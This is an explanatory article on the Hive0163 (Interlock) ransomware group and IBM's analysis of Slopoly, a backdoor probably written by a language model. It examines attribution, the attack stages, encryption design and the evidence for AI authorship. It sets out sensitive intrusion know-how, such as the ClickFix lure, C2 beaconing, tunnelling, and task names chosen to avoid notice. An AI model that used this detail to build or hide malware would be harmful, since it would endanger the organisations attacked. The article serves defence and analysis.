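# Hive0163, the ransomware group IBM linked to the AI-written Slopoly malware

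## Who Hive0163 is and how IBM tracks it

Hive0163 is the name that IBM X-Force, IBM's threat-intelligence and incident-response arm, uses for a group of cybercriminals who steal data in bulk from organisations, encrypt their victims' computer systems and demand payment. The group's ransomware, the program that does the encrypting, is called Interlock, and most reporting outside IBM uses that name for the group too. The group has carried out attacks since September 2024 and is financially motivated. The *Threat Actor Profile* (2026) from Health-ISAC, an association through which health-care organisations share security warnings, also calls it opportunistic.

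The group drew wider attention in March 2026, when IBM X-Force's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* described an attack from earlier that year. The attackers had installed a previously unknown backdoor, malware that lets an attacker keep remote control of an infected computer. IBM named it Slopoly and judged that it had probably been written by a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text and able to write prose and code on request. IBM considered the malware's engineering "mediocre at best". Its analysts were more concerned that an established extortion group had tried AI-written malware on a real victim and used it to keep access to a server for more than a week.

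### How the business works

Hive0163 often gets into a first computer at the target organisation through ClickFix, a trick that uses a fake verification or error page to get a user to paste and run a malicious command. It has also used fake installers for programs such as Microsoft Teams, which fetch the real program along with the malware so that the user notices nothing odd. It reportedly gets access from initial access brokers too, who are criminals that break into networks and sell or hand over the access to others.

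The attackers use the foothold to install a backdoor, which takes orders from their command-and-control (C2) server and reports back to it. Hive0163 has several backdoors that few or no other criminals seem to use. NodeSnake mostly fetches further malware, while InterlockRAT gives the operators a working command line on the infected machine. To get its tools past security software, the group runs many of them through a crypter, which hides malware inside a loader, a program that unpacks and runs it. The group keeps further tools on staging servers for download to victims' machines.

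From there the operators explore the network and look for data worth stealing. Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network-equipment maker Cisco, investigated an early Interlock case in which the attacker moved between machines mainly through Windows' built-in remote desktop feature and copied the victim's data to cloud storage that the attacker controlled. Encryption comes after the theft. A victim with good backups can restore encrypted files without paying, but backups don't prevent the stolen data from being published. Criminals therefore practise double extortion, demanding payment both for decryption and for not publishing the data. Interlock threatens to publish stolen data on its leak site, a website where a ransomware group names victims and releases their data. Health-ISAC reports that the site is called the Worldwide Secrets Blog and is on Tor, a network that conceals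 where a server is.

Many ransomware groups do not carry out all of this themselves. Under ransomware-as-a-service, developers let outside attackers, called affiliates, use their ransomware for a share of the proceeds. Rhysida, whose tools resemble Interlock's, has worked this way since at least May 2023. The arrangement complicates investigations because investigators can identify the supplier from an encryptor on a victim's disk, but they can't tell from it who broke in. Whether Interlock has affiliates therefore matters when working out who carried out an attack, and IBM's view is discussed below.

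### Clusters and their names

A security company investigating an intrusion seldom sees the people responsible, only the evidence they left. *Hesperus is Phosphorus* (Roa, Suarez-Roman and Tapiador, 2025) describes the usual method. Analysts record the victims, malware samples, tools, internet domains and server addresses from an intrusion and look for relationships among them. As they find more relationships, the connected evidence forms an activity cluster, which the company eventually names. The name refers to that evidence, and the further judgement that a single team is behind it is sometimes wrong. Analysts once attributed all intrusions involving Winnti, a remote-control program in use since 2010, to a "Winnti Group", but later found that several distinct groups had been using the program.

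Each company also works largely from its own telemetry, the activity records that security products collect from customers' machines. A company that had no product on the affected systems at the time cannot later check a competitor's findings. Sharing the records would help, but they are commercially valuable, and privacy rules or national-security law may forbid it. Roa and colleagues write that, as a result, where one company sees a single actor, another may see two or none.

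Different organisations may use different names for the same group. CrowdStrike, a security company, gives the example of a Russian group known as Cozy Bear, APT29, UNC2452 and Midnight Blizzard. In July 2026 Google changed its name for the group from APT29 to Ice Relic. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026), which announced the change, also warned that exact comparisons between different organisations' groups are rarely possible, since no two organisations see the same things. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used public catalogue of attackers and their methods, also cautions that one organisation's group may only partly overlap with another's. CrowdStrike and Microsoft have begun to map their names onto each other, though CrowdStrike doubts that a single standard is possible.

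Lists of equivalent names help, but a single error can wrongly connect many other names. Roa and colleagues collected 3,287 names and linked two names wherever a published list treated them as aliases. They counted all names connected by these links, directly or through other names, as one presumed actor. This gave 977 actors, most with a single name and only 2% with fifteen or more. The largest set held more than 500 names, and much of its size came from one link between Dark Seoul, the name of an operation, and Bronze Edison, the name of a group. The set implied 131,841 pairs of equivalent names, and removing that link cut the number by almost 35%. Public information alone was not enough to determine whether the link was correct.

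### IBM's "Hive" and "ITG" labels

IBM labels threat groups "ITG" or "Hive". ITG stands for "IBM threat group", according to Security Intelligence's *Exploring the Impact of the ITG08 Threat Group* (2020), a page for an IBM podcast. In *Threat actor naming conventions*, the security blogger Fortuna (2023) writes that IBM uses ITG followed by a number for both state-backed and criminal groups, and "Hive" for groups still in a research phase.

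That account is second-hand, but it is consistent with IBM's own practice. IBM X-Force's *Trapping a Mustang Panda* (2026) introduces a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group as "ITG27 (formerly Hive0154)", which shows that IBM can replace a Hive label with an ITG one. Neither prefix indicates whether a group is criminal or state-sponsored, since this espionage group has had both, and ITG23 is IBM's name for the criminal syndicate behind the TrickBot malware and Conti ransomware. Other companies use similar provisional labels. Google, for example, uses UNC, for "uncategorized", early in an investigation.

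If Fortuna's account is right, the Hive label indicates that IBM regards Hive0163's boundaries as open to revision. It doesn't mean that IBM knows little about the group, because a Hive label can last for years. IBM X-Force's *Hive0137 and AI-supplemented malware distribution* concerns a distributor of malicious email that IBM had followed under that label since October 2023. IBM still used the name Hive0163 in June 2026, in a study that drew on more than two years of observations.

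### From a cluster of actors to "the Interlock ransomware group"

IBM's description of Hive0163 has changed. In March 2026, IBM X-Force called it a cluster of financially motivated actors who had deployed Interlock ransomware in several major attacks around the world. Within the cluster, X-Force saw "several dynamic subclusters", smaller groupings that change over time. These had access to private crypters, malware frameworks and ransomware variants, which members of the group had probably developed at least in part. IBM also cautioned that although other companies report many of the group's backdoors as InterlockRAT, the ransomware that follows them may not always be Interlock.

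Three months later, IBM X-Force's *Interlock and Rhysida within the ransomware ecosystem* referred more simply to "Hive0163, aka the Interlock ransomware group", active since September 2024. IBM said the group did not appear to operate as ransomware-as-a-service. Health-ISAC stated this more firmly in August, calling Interlock a closed group.

The two descriptions are compatible, because a group can refuse to lend its ransomware to outsiders and still consist of several teams whose membership changes. But neither IBM text describes such a structure, and one technical detail leaves open whether the group has affiliates. The data NodeSnake sends when it first contacts its C2 server includes a "vendor ID", which IBM thinks may distinguish affiliates. IBM has found only two values in the samples it has examined. This is weak evidence for an affiliate programme, and the values could equally identify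 two teams within one group.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies issued *#StopRansomware* (2025), an advisory about "Interlock". The Talos and Health-ISAC reports are also about Interlock. These sources are evidence about Hive0163 only as far as IBM's match between the two names holds.

There are good reasons to accept the match. IBM holds the evidence behind the Hive0163 label and made the identification itself, whereas some of the mistakes that Roa and colleagues traced arose when a third party matched names that others had coined. One catalogue, for example, listed Grizzly Steppe as an alias of APT29, although the US government had used that name for an operation involving two separate Russian groups. The name "Interlock" also came from the criminals, whose encryptor adds misspelt forms of it to the names of the files it locks. Large criminal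 groups name themselves as part of their branding, and security companies often adopt those names, as Infosecurity Europe's *What's in a Name?* notes. Two companies that both find the encryptor on victims' machines can at least agree on the ransomware without sharing telemetry.

The match is less certain when defenders stop an intrusion before any encryption, because investigators then have only the earlier tools to go on, and some of those have other users. Supper, one of Hive0163's backdoors, also turns up in Rhysida attacks, so finding it does not show who carried out an attack. IBM judges with medium to high confidence that the malware families it studied belong to a fairly small number of users, but this does not mean that each family belongs to one group. The subclusters also make attribution harder, because two Interlock attacks by different teams could look quite different, and the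 people behind one may not know a method used in the other. If Hive0163 does sometimes use other ransomware, a count of Interlock victims will miss some of its attacks.

Searching only for IBM's label, by contrast, finds too little. The *Hive0163* entry in Malpedia, a malware catalogue maintained by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, connects the group with Interlock in its description but lists only one associated malware family, Slopoly. A reader would have to look under other names to find the group's other malware.

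### Timeline

IBM dates the start of the group's ransomware operations to September 2024, but some of the tools are older. The earliest samples of JunkFiction, the crypter that Hive0163 prefers, date from May 2024, and the first known copies of Supper, from that July, were already wrapped in it. At least some of the developers were therefore at work before the first Interlock attacks. IBM's long study was published no later than 16 June 2026, when the security company SOC Prime published a summary of it, *Interlock and Rhysida* (2026).

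| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Hive0163 begins ransomware operations, according to IBM X-Force |
| 22 July 2025 | CISA and partner agencies publish their advisory on Interlock |
| Early 2026 | IBM finds Slopoly while investigating an Interlock attack |
| 12 March 2026 | IBM X-Force publishes its report on Slopoly |
| 18 March 2026 | Amazon's threat-intelligence team reports an Interlock intrusion that exploited a software flaw in a device at the edge of a network |
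| By 16 June 2026 | IBM X-Force publishes its long study of Interlock and Rhysida |
| 10 August 2026 | Health-ISAC publishes its profile of Interlock |

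## The early-2026 attack, stage by stage

Almost everything publicly known about this attack comes from IBM X-Force, which investigated it as an incident responder. Its account combines what IBM found on the victim's systems, such as the attackers' installation of InterlockRAT, with descriptions of what the tools can do in general. For example, InterlockRAT can relay an attacker's traffic into a company's internal network, but IBM does not say whether anyone used it for that in this case. IBM also calls its diagram of the attack simplified, so the diagram may omit some steps.

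### ClickFix

The intrusion began with a ClickFix attack. In the version IBM X-Force describes, a web page that imitates a CAPTCHA copies a malicious script to the user's clipboard and gives instructions that look like part of the test. The user presses Windows+R to open the Run dialog, Ctrl+V to paste the script, and Enter to run it. In earlier Interlock cases, according to CISA, the pasted text started PowerShell, the scripting language built into Windows. The commands were encoded in Base64, which turns readable text into a string of letters and digits, so even a user who looked at the text before pressing Enter would have learned little from it.

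The method works because the user starts the malware. The browser downloads no program to scan or warn about, and the script runs with the user's permissions. IBM does not say which website showed the page in this case or whether an initial access broker was involved.

IBM recommends disabling the Windows+R shortcut, which many office workers never use. It also recommends monitoring RunMRU, the entry in the Windows registry (the system's settings database) that stores a history of commands entered in the Run dialog. A long PowerShell command in that history is a strong sign of ClickFix if the computer's user has no reason to write one.

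Monitoring catches the command only after it has run, but that can still be early enough. In the early Interlock case that Cisco Talos investigated, about 17 days passed between the first compromise and the encryption, so an alert on the first day would have left the defenders more than two weeks to respond. Neither measure would catch a page that sent the user to another window, such as the PowerShell prompt. CISA's broader advice, which covers more of these variants, is to filter web traffic to keep users away from malicious sites, train staff to recognise such tricks, and restrict command-line and scripting permissions.

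### NodeSnake and InterlockRAT

The pasted script installed NodeSnake, a JavaScript backdoor that runs on Node.js, a legitimate program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. NodeSnake collects information about the computer, including its own process's privileges, and sends it to its C2 server. It then contacts the server at intervals for commands.

IBM X-Force listed eight NodeSnake commands in March 2026. Three download and run more malware, each in a different file format. Another runs a single command on the computer and returns the output. The remaining four let the operators change how often NodeSnake checks in, make it survive a restart, update it or shut it down. On Windows, NodeSnake survives a restart by adding a registry entry that launches it when the user logs in. By June, IBM X-Force had found a newer version that could also take screenshots.

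NodeSnake thus gives the attackers a foothold and lets them see what sort of machine they have reached before they send it a better tool. NodeSnake is less suited to exploring a network by hand, because each command has to wait for the next check-in.

InterlockRAT, also written in JavaScript, was the better tool in this attack. It communicates over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open in both directions, so the operators can send a command at any moment. It can also open a reverse shell, which gives the attacker an interactive command line on the victim's computer over an outgoing connection from that computer. Attackers prefer to have the infected machine start the connection because firewalls usually block uninvited connections from outside and let most outgoing ones through.

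InterlockRAT's other main function is to tunnel traffic through the infected computer. For example, a company's file server may accept connections only from inside the company's network. An outside attacker can send traffic to an infected office computer, which forwards it to the server, so the connection appears to come from the office computer.

The reverse shell can also disguise an intruder's movements. In its June study, IBM X-Force described operators who moved between machines mainly through remote desktop, as the attacker in the Talos case did. They started these sessions from an InterlockRAT shell, so the sessions looked like local remote-desktop logins. A defender searching for logins from foreign addresses would have missed them. IBM did not connect this observation to the Slopoly case specifically.

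Both backdoors had a built-in list of C2 addresses. Most were hostnames from Cloudflare's tunnel service, which relays traffic to a server without revealing its IP address, and the rest were plain IP addresses. Blocking one address therefore may not cut the attackers off.

In August 2026, the security company Sophos treated "NodeSnake" and "Interlock RAT" as two names for one tool. IBM believes they probably belong to one framework but distinguishes them by what they do. The distinction helps investigators, because finding only NodeSnake may mean that the operators have not yet started working manually inside the network.

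### Slopoly, AzCopy and Advanced IP Scanner

Once they had this access, the attackers installed Slopoly on a server. IBM X-Force says this happened late in the attack, and says only that Hive0163 used "the backdoor" to do it. The Hacker News, reporting on IBM's findings, took that backdoor to be InterlockRAT.

Slopoly is a PowerShell script that sends basic information about the infected computer to its C2 server every 30 seconds and checks for a new command every 50 seconds. It runs any command it receives through the Windows command prompt and returns the result. The attackers kept it running with a scheduled task, a Windows feature that starts programs automatically. As IBM describes it, Slopoly has no interactive shell or tunnel, so it gave the attackers another way to reach the infected computer but no ability that InterlockRAT lacked.

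The attackers also brought in two legitimate programs. Advanced IP Scanner is a free tool that administrators use to list the devices on a network. An intruder can use the list to find machines that might be worth attacking. AzCopy is Microsoft's tool for copying files to and from Azure, its cloud service. It moves large amounts of data quickly, and its transfers can pass for routine work because both the program and the destination are Microsoft's. A company that uses Azure itself would find such transfers hard to block.

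The attackers probably used AzCopy to steal data in this attack. CISA reported in 2025 that Interlock's operators had used it to upload victims' data to Azure storage. The attacker in the Cisco Talos case used Azure Storage Explorer, a graphical program that relies on AzCopy to transfer files. IBM X-Force later found AzCopy on a staging server that it believes Hive0163 operates.

For the Slopoly case, IBM reports only that the attackers deployed AzCopy. It does not say when they ran it, where the data went, or in what order they deployed Slopoly, the scanner and AzCopy. Intruders normally map a network before choosing what to copy, so the scan may well have come earlier than its place in IBM's account suggests.

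### The Interlock encryptor

The last stage was the Interlock ransomware. IBM X-Force recovered a Windows version, wrapped in the JunkFiction loader. Operators can point the program at a single file or folder. If they don't, it searches every drive it can find, ending with the one that holds Windows. They can also have it run with system-level privileges, which it gets by creating a scheduled task. It then deletes the task to remove the traces.

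A program such as a database may lock the files it is using, which prevents ransomware from encrypting them. Interlock finds and stops such programs with Restart Manager, a part of Windows meant for software installers. It leaves a ransom note in each folder where it encrypts files and can delete itself when it finishes. *Interlock Ransomware’s Targeted Attacks on Companies*, an analysis by the South Korean security company AhnLab, reports that Interlock works faster by running parallel tasks, the number of which depends on the number of processor cores. On an eight-core machine, eight tasks search for files while sixteen encrypt them.

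#### One private key for a thousand files

Interlock combines two standard encryption methods, using AES to encrypt the files and RSA to protect the AES keys. AES locks and unlocks data with the same key and is fast enough for whole disks. RSA uses a pair of keys, so anyone with the public key can lock data that only the holder of the matching private key can unlock. Interlock uses RSA only for the AES keys because it is too slow for large files.

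On a server with 1,000 files, the encryptor would create 1,000 AES keys and encrypt each file with a different one. It would then encrypt each AES key with the attackers' public RSA key and append the encrypted key to the file. The victim cannot recover the AES keys without the matching private key, which has never been on the victim's network. Someone who has the private key can decrypt the AES key attached to each file and use it to decrypt that file.

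The attackers therefore need to keep only one secret for all 1,000 files. Their program can also encrypt files without contacting the attackers, so disconnecting the server from the internet will not stop it.

A victim can extract the public key from the encryptor, but that key can only be used to encrypt. AhnLab found that Interlock's RSA keys are 4,096 bits long, so deriving the private key would mean factoring a number with more than 1,200 digits, which no publicly known method can do. Guessing an AES key is equally infeasible, and a correct guess would decrypt only one file. AhnLab concluded that the traces left on an infected machine are not enough to decrypt the files.

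The build in IBM's case had a new option that stores the encrypted keys in a separate folder instead of attaching them to the files. This doesn't make the keys any easier for the victim to read. But if someone deletes the folder during the clean-up, thinking it is malware debris, even the attackers' private key can no longer restore the files.

#### Weak keys in other builds

Encryption like this can fail if the program creates its keys carelessly. Malware Cake Factory's *Interlock Ransomware* examines an older build for FreeBSD, an operating system used mostly on servers, and finds such a flaw. The program takes its AES keys from a simple random-number function whose entire output is determined by one starting value. It calculates that value from the time, the processor time it has used and the number of running programs, all of which an investigator might narrow down. But several parts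 of the program draw numbers from the sequence at once, in an unrecorded order, so knowing the starting value would not be enough to tell which numbers went into which file's key. The analysis calls the flaw real but does not claim that it is easy to exploit.

The FreeBSD build also leaves most of a large file untouched. It encrypts one megabyte, skips one, encrypts another, skips two, and so on, with ever larger gaps. On a 10-gigabyte disk image, it encrypts only about 140 megabytes, and a specialist might be able to salvage some of the rest.

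Mikhalov's *InterLock* (2026), a summary for the security company SOC Prime, reports that weak keys may allow file recovery and advises victims with reliable timestamps to attempt it. That advice concerns builds that add ".interlock" to file names and encrypt with AES in CBC mode. The build IBM found adds different endings and uses GCM mode through the widely used OpenSSL cryptography library. IBM reports no weak keys or gaps in this build, so the hope of recovery does not carry over to the early-2026 attack.

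Another approach is to record the random numbers that the ransomware uses to create its keys. *Intercepting entropy hooking PRNG to recover ransomware encryption keys* demonstrates this on Babuk, a different ransomware family. An analyst who understands the encryption method can use the recorded numbers to build a decryption tool. The recording software must be running on the computer before the attack, so this approach can't help an organisation that first seeks help afterwards.

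Backups remain the practical way to recover encrypted files. CISA recommends keeping them offline and in a form that nobody can alter or delete, because an intruder with administrator rights may otherwise reach them. Some victims may also have Windows snapshots of earlier file versions. AhnLab found that the build it examined, unlike much other ransomware, does not delete these snapshots, though the operators could still remove them by hand.

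#### Why Interlock skips some files

Interlock skips folders that Windows needs, such as Windows and Boot, and file types such as programs, system libraries and drivers. AhnLab explains this as a precaution against damaging the system. The attackers want the computer to still start so that the victim can read the ransom note and contact them. The build AhnLab analyzed also skips the note, for the same reason, and files that already have Interlock's extension, to avoid encrypting them twice. The FreeBSD version does the same on VMware ESXi, a system that runs many virtual machines on one physical server. It encrypts the virtual machines' data but spares the files ESXi needs to start.

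The encryptor skips ProgramData and PowerShell scripts, so it would not have touched the Slopoly backdoor, a PowerShell script that the attackers had put in a subfolder of ProgramData. This may help explain how IBM could recover the script from a server in a ransomware attack. It also means that restoring the encrypted files would not have removed the attackers' access.

### Live trial or spare way in

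IBM X-Force thinks the attackers were probably testing Slopoly, and compares its use to a "live-fire exercise", a military drill with real ammunition. It bases the comparison on Slopoly's late deployment and the presence of other backdoors. An intruder who relies on a single untested program may lose the whole operation if it crashes or sets off an alarm. Because NodeSnake and InterlockRAT were already in place, Hive0163 could continue the attack if Slopoly failed, and would learn how the new program behaved on a real company's server.

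The same evidence could also have a more ordinary explanation, that Slopoly was a backup way in. Interlock's operators are known to keep several. *Amazon threat intelligence teams identify Interlock ransomware campaign targeting enterprise firewalls*, published by Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes intrusions that began with a flaw in Cisco's firewall-management software. The group had built one backdoor in both JavaScript and Java, and had also deployed ScreenConnect, a commercial remote-support program. AWS calls this "buying insurance" because if defenders remove one backdoor, the attackers still have another.

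A case in the June study by IBM X-Force is closer to the Slopoly attack in its timing, although IBM links it to Rhysida. The operators installed the Supper backdoor within minutes of the first infection. Five days later, while they still had access, they added a second copy that connected to different servers. Supper had been in use for more than a year by then, so the second copy was hardly an experiment. Ransomware operators evidently add a late backdoor alongside a working one even when they aren't testing new malware.

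Slopoly would also have made a sensible backup. NodeSnake and InterlockRAT share code, and IBM has seen them contact the same C2 servers, so a defender who discovers one has a good chance of finding and blocking the other. Slopoly was a separate program, and IBM lists a separate server for it.

Hive0163 already had Supper, and CISA had found Interlock's operators using the commercial remote-access programs ScreenConnect and AnyDesk. Any of these would have made a dependable spare. The choice of a new script with fewer functions is therefore the best argument for a trial, since it suggests that someone wanted to see what the script could do. But a new program can also be useful as a spare, because security products that look for known malware will not recognise it. IBM accordingly advises defenders to give priority to detecting suspicious behaviour over recognising particular malware.

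IBM could not recover any of the commands sent through Slopoly, which might have shown whether the attackers were testing it or keeping it as a spare. A few harmless test commands would suggest a trial, and a long period without commands would suggest a spare. Neither description would fit well if the attackers had used Slopoly to search for data or prepare the encryption. Slopoly's absence from IBM's June list of the group's main malware is only weak evidence that a trial led nowhere, because a spare tool that the group used once might also be left out.

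Slopoly could have been both a backup and a trial, since a spare backdoor is a low-risk place to test new software. IBM cites its late deployment alongside working backdoors as evidence of a trial, but that pattern is too common to count for much. The case for a trial rests more on Slopoly being new and less capable than the tools the group already had. In its summary, IBM says only that the timing "could indicate" such an exercise.

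### What IBM did not publish or recover

IBM has not identified the victim, its country or its industry, and dates the attack only to "early 2026". It does not say when the attackers first got in or when they encrypted the files, so the length of the whole intrusion is unknown. Slopoly kept access to one server for "more than a week", but IBM X-Force's account does not show whether that access ended before or after the encryption.

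IBM also does not say how many machines were encrypted or how much data was stolen, and it does not mention a ransom demand or payment. CISA had reported in July 2025 that Interlock's operators had so far encrypted virtual machines and left physical servers and workstations alone, but IBM does not say which kind of server this was. A ransom note would probably not have shown the amount demanded, because Interlock's notes name no sum. According to CISA, victims learn the price only when they contact the group.

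The Hacker News reported correctly that the commands the attackers ran are unknown. Several other accounts filled the gaps with details that IBM's report does not support:

- **Data theft through Slopoly.** SC Media's *AI-generated malware Slopoly used in Interlock ransomware attacks* credits the access that Slopoly provided with "facilitating significant data exfiltration", citing the news site Bleeping Computer. OECD's *AI-Generated Slopoly Malware Used in Hive0163 Ransomware Attacks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary according to which Slopoly "enabled" data theft. IBM reports neither an amount nor any theft through Slopoly. If the attackers did copy data, AzCopy is the likelier tool.

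- **When the theft took place.** One page by Tech Jacks Solutions has the data leaving the network during Slopoly's week on the server. Another page by Tech Jacks Solutions has the theft begin only after more than a week of access. The two versions conflict, and IBM's account gives no basis for either.

- **The victims.** Tech Jacks Solutions also lists health care, education and the public sector among the "confirmed victims". Interlock has attacked organisations in all three, but IBM does not place the victim of this attack in any of them.

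- **What the ordinary tools did.** Paganini (2026), in *AI-assisted Slopoly malware powers Hive0163’s ransomware campaigns*, writes that the attackers used AzCopy and Advanced IP Scanner to expand their access and move through the network. A scanner can help an intruder choose the next machine, but it does not open it, and AzCopy copies files to and from cloud storage. Hive Pro's *AI-Assisted Slopoly Backdoor Powers Interlock Ransomware Intrusion* assigns the tools more plausible roles, with the scanner used for "extensive reconnaissance" and AzCopy for preparing the theft. It presents both as established facts, whereas IBM confirms only that the attackers deployed the tools.

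- **The number of attacks.** Paganini's headline refers to "campaigns", and the OECD and SC Media entries both write of "attacks". The title of IBM's article may have encouraged this, since it also uses the plural. The investigation it describes found Slopoly in one attack, on one server.

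## What the Slopoly code shows about AI authorship

IBM recovered one part of Slopoly, the PowerShell script that ran on the victim's server. The case for AI authorship rests on that script, because no prompts, account records or earlier drafts are public. IBM X-Force wrote that its analysis "strongly suggests" an LLM developed the script, and elsewhere called this likely. It also uploaded a redacted copy to VirusTotal, where security researchers share malware samples, so other analysts can check at least some of IBM's description.

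### What the script does

Slopoly regularly sends its C2 server a message that IBM calls a heartbeat, which lets the operators see which machines they still control. The message is an ordinary web request that includes the computer's public IP address and name, the current user's name, whether the script has administrator rights, and a session ID that probably lets the operators tell infected machines apart.

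Slopoly requests commands in a separate message, which it sends only every 50 seconds. An operator would therefore wait about 25 seconds on average for each command to start, which would make exploring a network tedious. The backdoor is still dangerous. Agnes Ramos-Beauchamp, a malware reverse engineer at IBM, told the technology news site IT Brew that even a simple PowerShell backdoor can let an attacker download more malware, steal data and move across a network.

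Slopoly survives restarts through a scheduled task named "Runtime Broker". Windows has a real component of that name, which manages permissions for some apps, so an administrator skimming the task list could easily overlook the malicious task. Checking what the task starts exposes the disguise, because it starts a PowerShell script, while the real Runtime Broker is a program in a Windows system folder.

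IBM thinks the script came from a builder, a program that fills in a template with the settings for one attack. The script contains a timestamp and several fixed values that fit this explanation, including the session ID, the server's address, the contact intervals and the name of a mutex, a marker that programs use to avoid running twice. But IBM never recovered the builder, and someone filling in a template by hand could have left much the same values.

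The attackers also had software on the C2 server, which displayed a login page while it was active. IBM therefore treats the script as the client of a larger C2 framework, a set of programs for controlling infected machines. Because neither the builder nor the server software is public, the evidence of AI authorship covers only the client.

### Thousands of contacts a day

Slopoly sends its server a heartbeat every 30 seconds and a request for commands every 50 seconds. Over seven days, that comes to 20,160 heartbeats and 12,096 requests, or 32,256 contacts. The real total may have been higher, because the attackers had access for more than a week, or lower if the infected server was off for a time or a slow command delayed the schedule.

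Defenders can find such traffic without knowing anything about Slopoly. Many companies log which outside addresses each of their computers contacts and when, and software can measure the gaps between contacts. A person browsing the web produces irregular gaps and stops at night, whereas Slopoly's heartbeats would continue every 30 seconds overnight. If its two timers started together, the combined pattern would repeat every 150 seconds.

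Update checkers and monitoring programs also contact their servers at fixed intervals, so regular traffic alone does not prove that a computer has malware. Analysts have to consider the destination too. If a server suddenly starts contacting an unfamiliar domain thousands of times a day and no other computer in the company does so, it is worth investigating.

Malware authors often try to hide the pattern with jitter, random variation in the timing. With 20% jitter, a 30-second interval would vary between 24 and 36 seconds. The Slopoly script contains a jitter function but never uses it. Even if it did, the number of contacts would stay about the same, so the traffic could still stand out because of its volume. NodeSnake's operators can change its intervals with a command, but IBM describes no such command for Slopoly.

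The schedule would have made Slopoly easier to find if a defender was monitoring the server's traffic, but IBM does not say whether anyone was.

### IBM's signs of an LLM author

Four of IBM's signs of AI authorship are extensive comments, logging, error handling and clear variable names. Comments are notes for human readers that the computer ignores, and error handling deals with failures so that the program doesn't crash. LLMs tend to include all four even in short scripts. Careful programmers include them too, and they appear in much of the published code that criminals can copy.

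Easily readable malware like Slopoly is common. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (Pianese, Orbinato and colleagues, 2026) collected 830 malicious PowerShell scripts and checked them for obfuscation, the deliberate scrambling of code to hide its purpose. Only 25% were counted as obfuscated, even though a script qualified if the detection tool flagged a single line. The collection is not a fair sample of criminals' work, since it includes scripts from Nishang and PowerSploit, two toolkits for security testers. But both toolkits are older than the LLMs that could write such code, and anyone can copy from them.

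Pianese and colleagues also note that malware authors normally obfuscate a script after writing it. Slopoly's clear variable names may therefore mean only that someone skipped that step.

The logging is a slightly better sign of AI authorship. Slopoly keeps a detailed log on the infected computer, which helps a developer find mistakes but also gives investigators a record to read. An experienced malware author would probably remove the logging before an attack. An LLM might well add it, because logging is normal in ordinary software. But a human still testing the program would also want a log, and IBM thinks the attackers were probably testing it.

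These four signs should not count as four separate pieces of evidence, because a programmer who writes plenty of comments usually also chooses clear names and handles errors. Suppose, for illustration, that each sign is four times as common in LLM-written scripts as in human-written ones. If the signs were independent, finding all four would favour an LLM by 256 to 1. If they always occurred together, finding all four would favour an LLM by only 4 to 1.

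The unused jitter function is better evidence of careless editing than of an AI author. IBM suggests that it may be left over from repeated revisions with an LLM, which is plausible because a model may write a function in one version and stop using it in the next without anyone noticing. But people also abandon half-finished features, and a programmer who copies code from another backdoor may include functions the new program doesn't need.

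The remaining sign is a comment describing the script as a "Polymorphic C2 Persistence Client", although the script cannot change its own code while it runs. IBM considers this a strong indicator of AI authorship because it regards such exaggeration as typical of AI-generated software. LLM-generated descriptions of code often exaggerate what it does, and a model may repeat an impressive word from the request.

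The comment may be less wrong than IBM suggests, because security researchers also use "polymorphic" for malware whose copies differ from one another, which makes them harder to recognise by a fixed signature. IBM says the builder may give each new Slopoly script different settings and function names. It regards this as standard practice for builders, not real polymorphism, but a human developer could have used the word in the looser sense. Criminals also have reasons to exaggerate, especially if they hope to sell a tool.

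Slopoly also looks out of place among the group's other malware. NodeSnake compresses and encrypts its messages, and the JunkFiction loader hides its working code among long stretches of useless instructions. IBM describes nothing comparable in Slopoly. This suggests that someone other than the usual developers wrote it, or that those developers worked differently, possibly by using an LLM.

Even so, experienced developers sometimes choose plain code. In its June study, IBM X-Force reported that the latest versions of the JunkFiction downloader no longer used their original obfuscation and were much simpler, probably to avoid detection. These versions run a short PowerShell script to contact the C2 server. The group's own programmers could therefore have had a reason to write code as plain as Slopoly's.

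### How well detectors recognise LLM-written code

In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well software can recognise code that an LLM has written or altered. They trained two versions of a small language model, one on machine-written code and the other on human-written code. Their detector splits a file into tokens, each a word or part of one, and compares how likely each token is under each version. The file's score is the average difference.

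The researchers tested the detector on 2,541 human-written files and 11,773 files in which LLMs had written some or all of the code. For some LLM files, one model summarised a human's program and another wrote a new program from the summary alone. For others, a model completed, filled in or revised human code. The LLMs included strong recent models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6.

Xu and colleagues set the detector to raise a false alarm on 1% of the human files. At that setting, its best version caught 48.4% of the files with AI-written code. Six older methods, most of which rely on how predictable a piece of code is, each caught less than 1%. The new detector also rarely raised false alarms on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, when few programmers had AI help, flagging between 0.55% and 0.81% of them, depending on the version.

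An alarm's reliability also depends on how common LLM-written code is. Suppose a security company checks 1,000 scripts and LLMs wrote 100 of them. A detector with these error rates would correctly flag about 48 and wrongly flag 9, so 84% of its alarms would be right. If LLMs wrote only 10 of the 1,000, it would correctly flag about 5 and wrongly flag about 10, so most of its alarms would be wrong. IBM does not estimate how much malware LLMs were writing in early 2026.

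The study partly supports IBM's attention to comments. A simpler version of the detector caught 47.1% of the AI-involved files, but only 21.4% after the researchers removed the comments. Given only the comments, it caught 22.9%. Comments therefore reveal a good deal about who wrote a file. But the detector learned from the content of thousands of files, whereas IBM cited the large number of comments in Slopoly. The experiment does not show that having many comments indicates an LLM.

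It does not test the unused function either, because the method that produced many of the AI-written files also removed unused code.

AI-written code is harder to detect when it is mixed with human code. Xu and colleagues scored detectors out of 100, penalizing both missed AI files and false alarms. A detector that labels every file human gets between 33 and 40. The simpler detector scored 87 to 89 on files that an LLM wrote entirely, but only 45 to 63 on files that mixed human and AI code. If someone in Hive0163 asked a model to rework an existing backdoor, the result would be closer to the mixed files.

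Individual passages, such as a single comment or function, are even riskier evidence. A version of the detector that judged code line by line wrongly flagged 17% of the lines in the pre-2022 files as AI-written.

These figures describe the detector's performance, not that of IBM's analysts, who examined a single script themselves. The test files came from public code repositories rather than malware collections. Xu and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on how well the detector would work in practice. They found that false alarms were about ten times as frequent in the worst-affected programming language as on average, so the overall rate may not hold for PowerShell.

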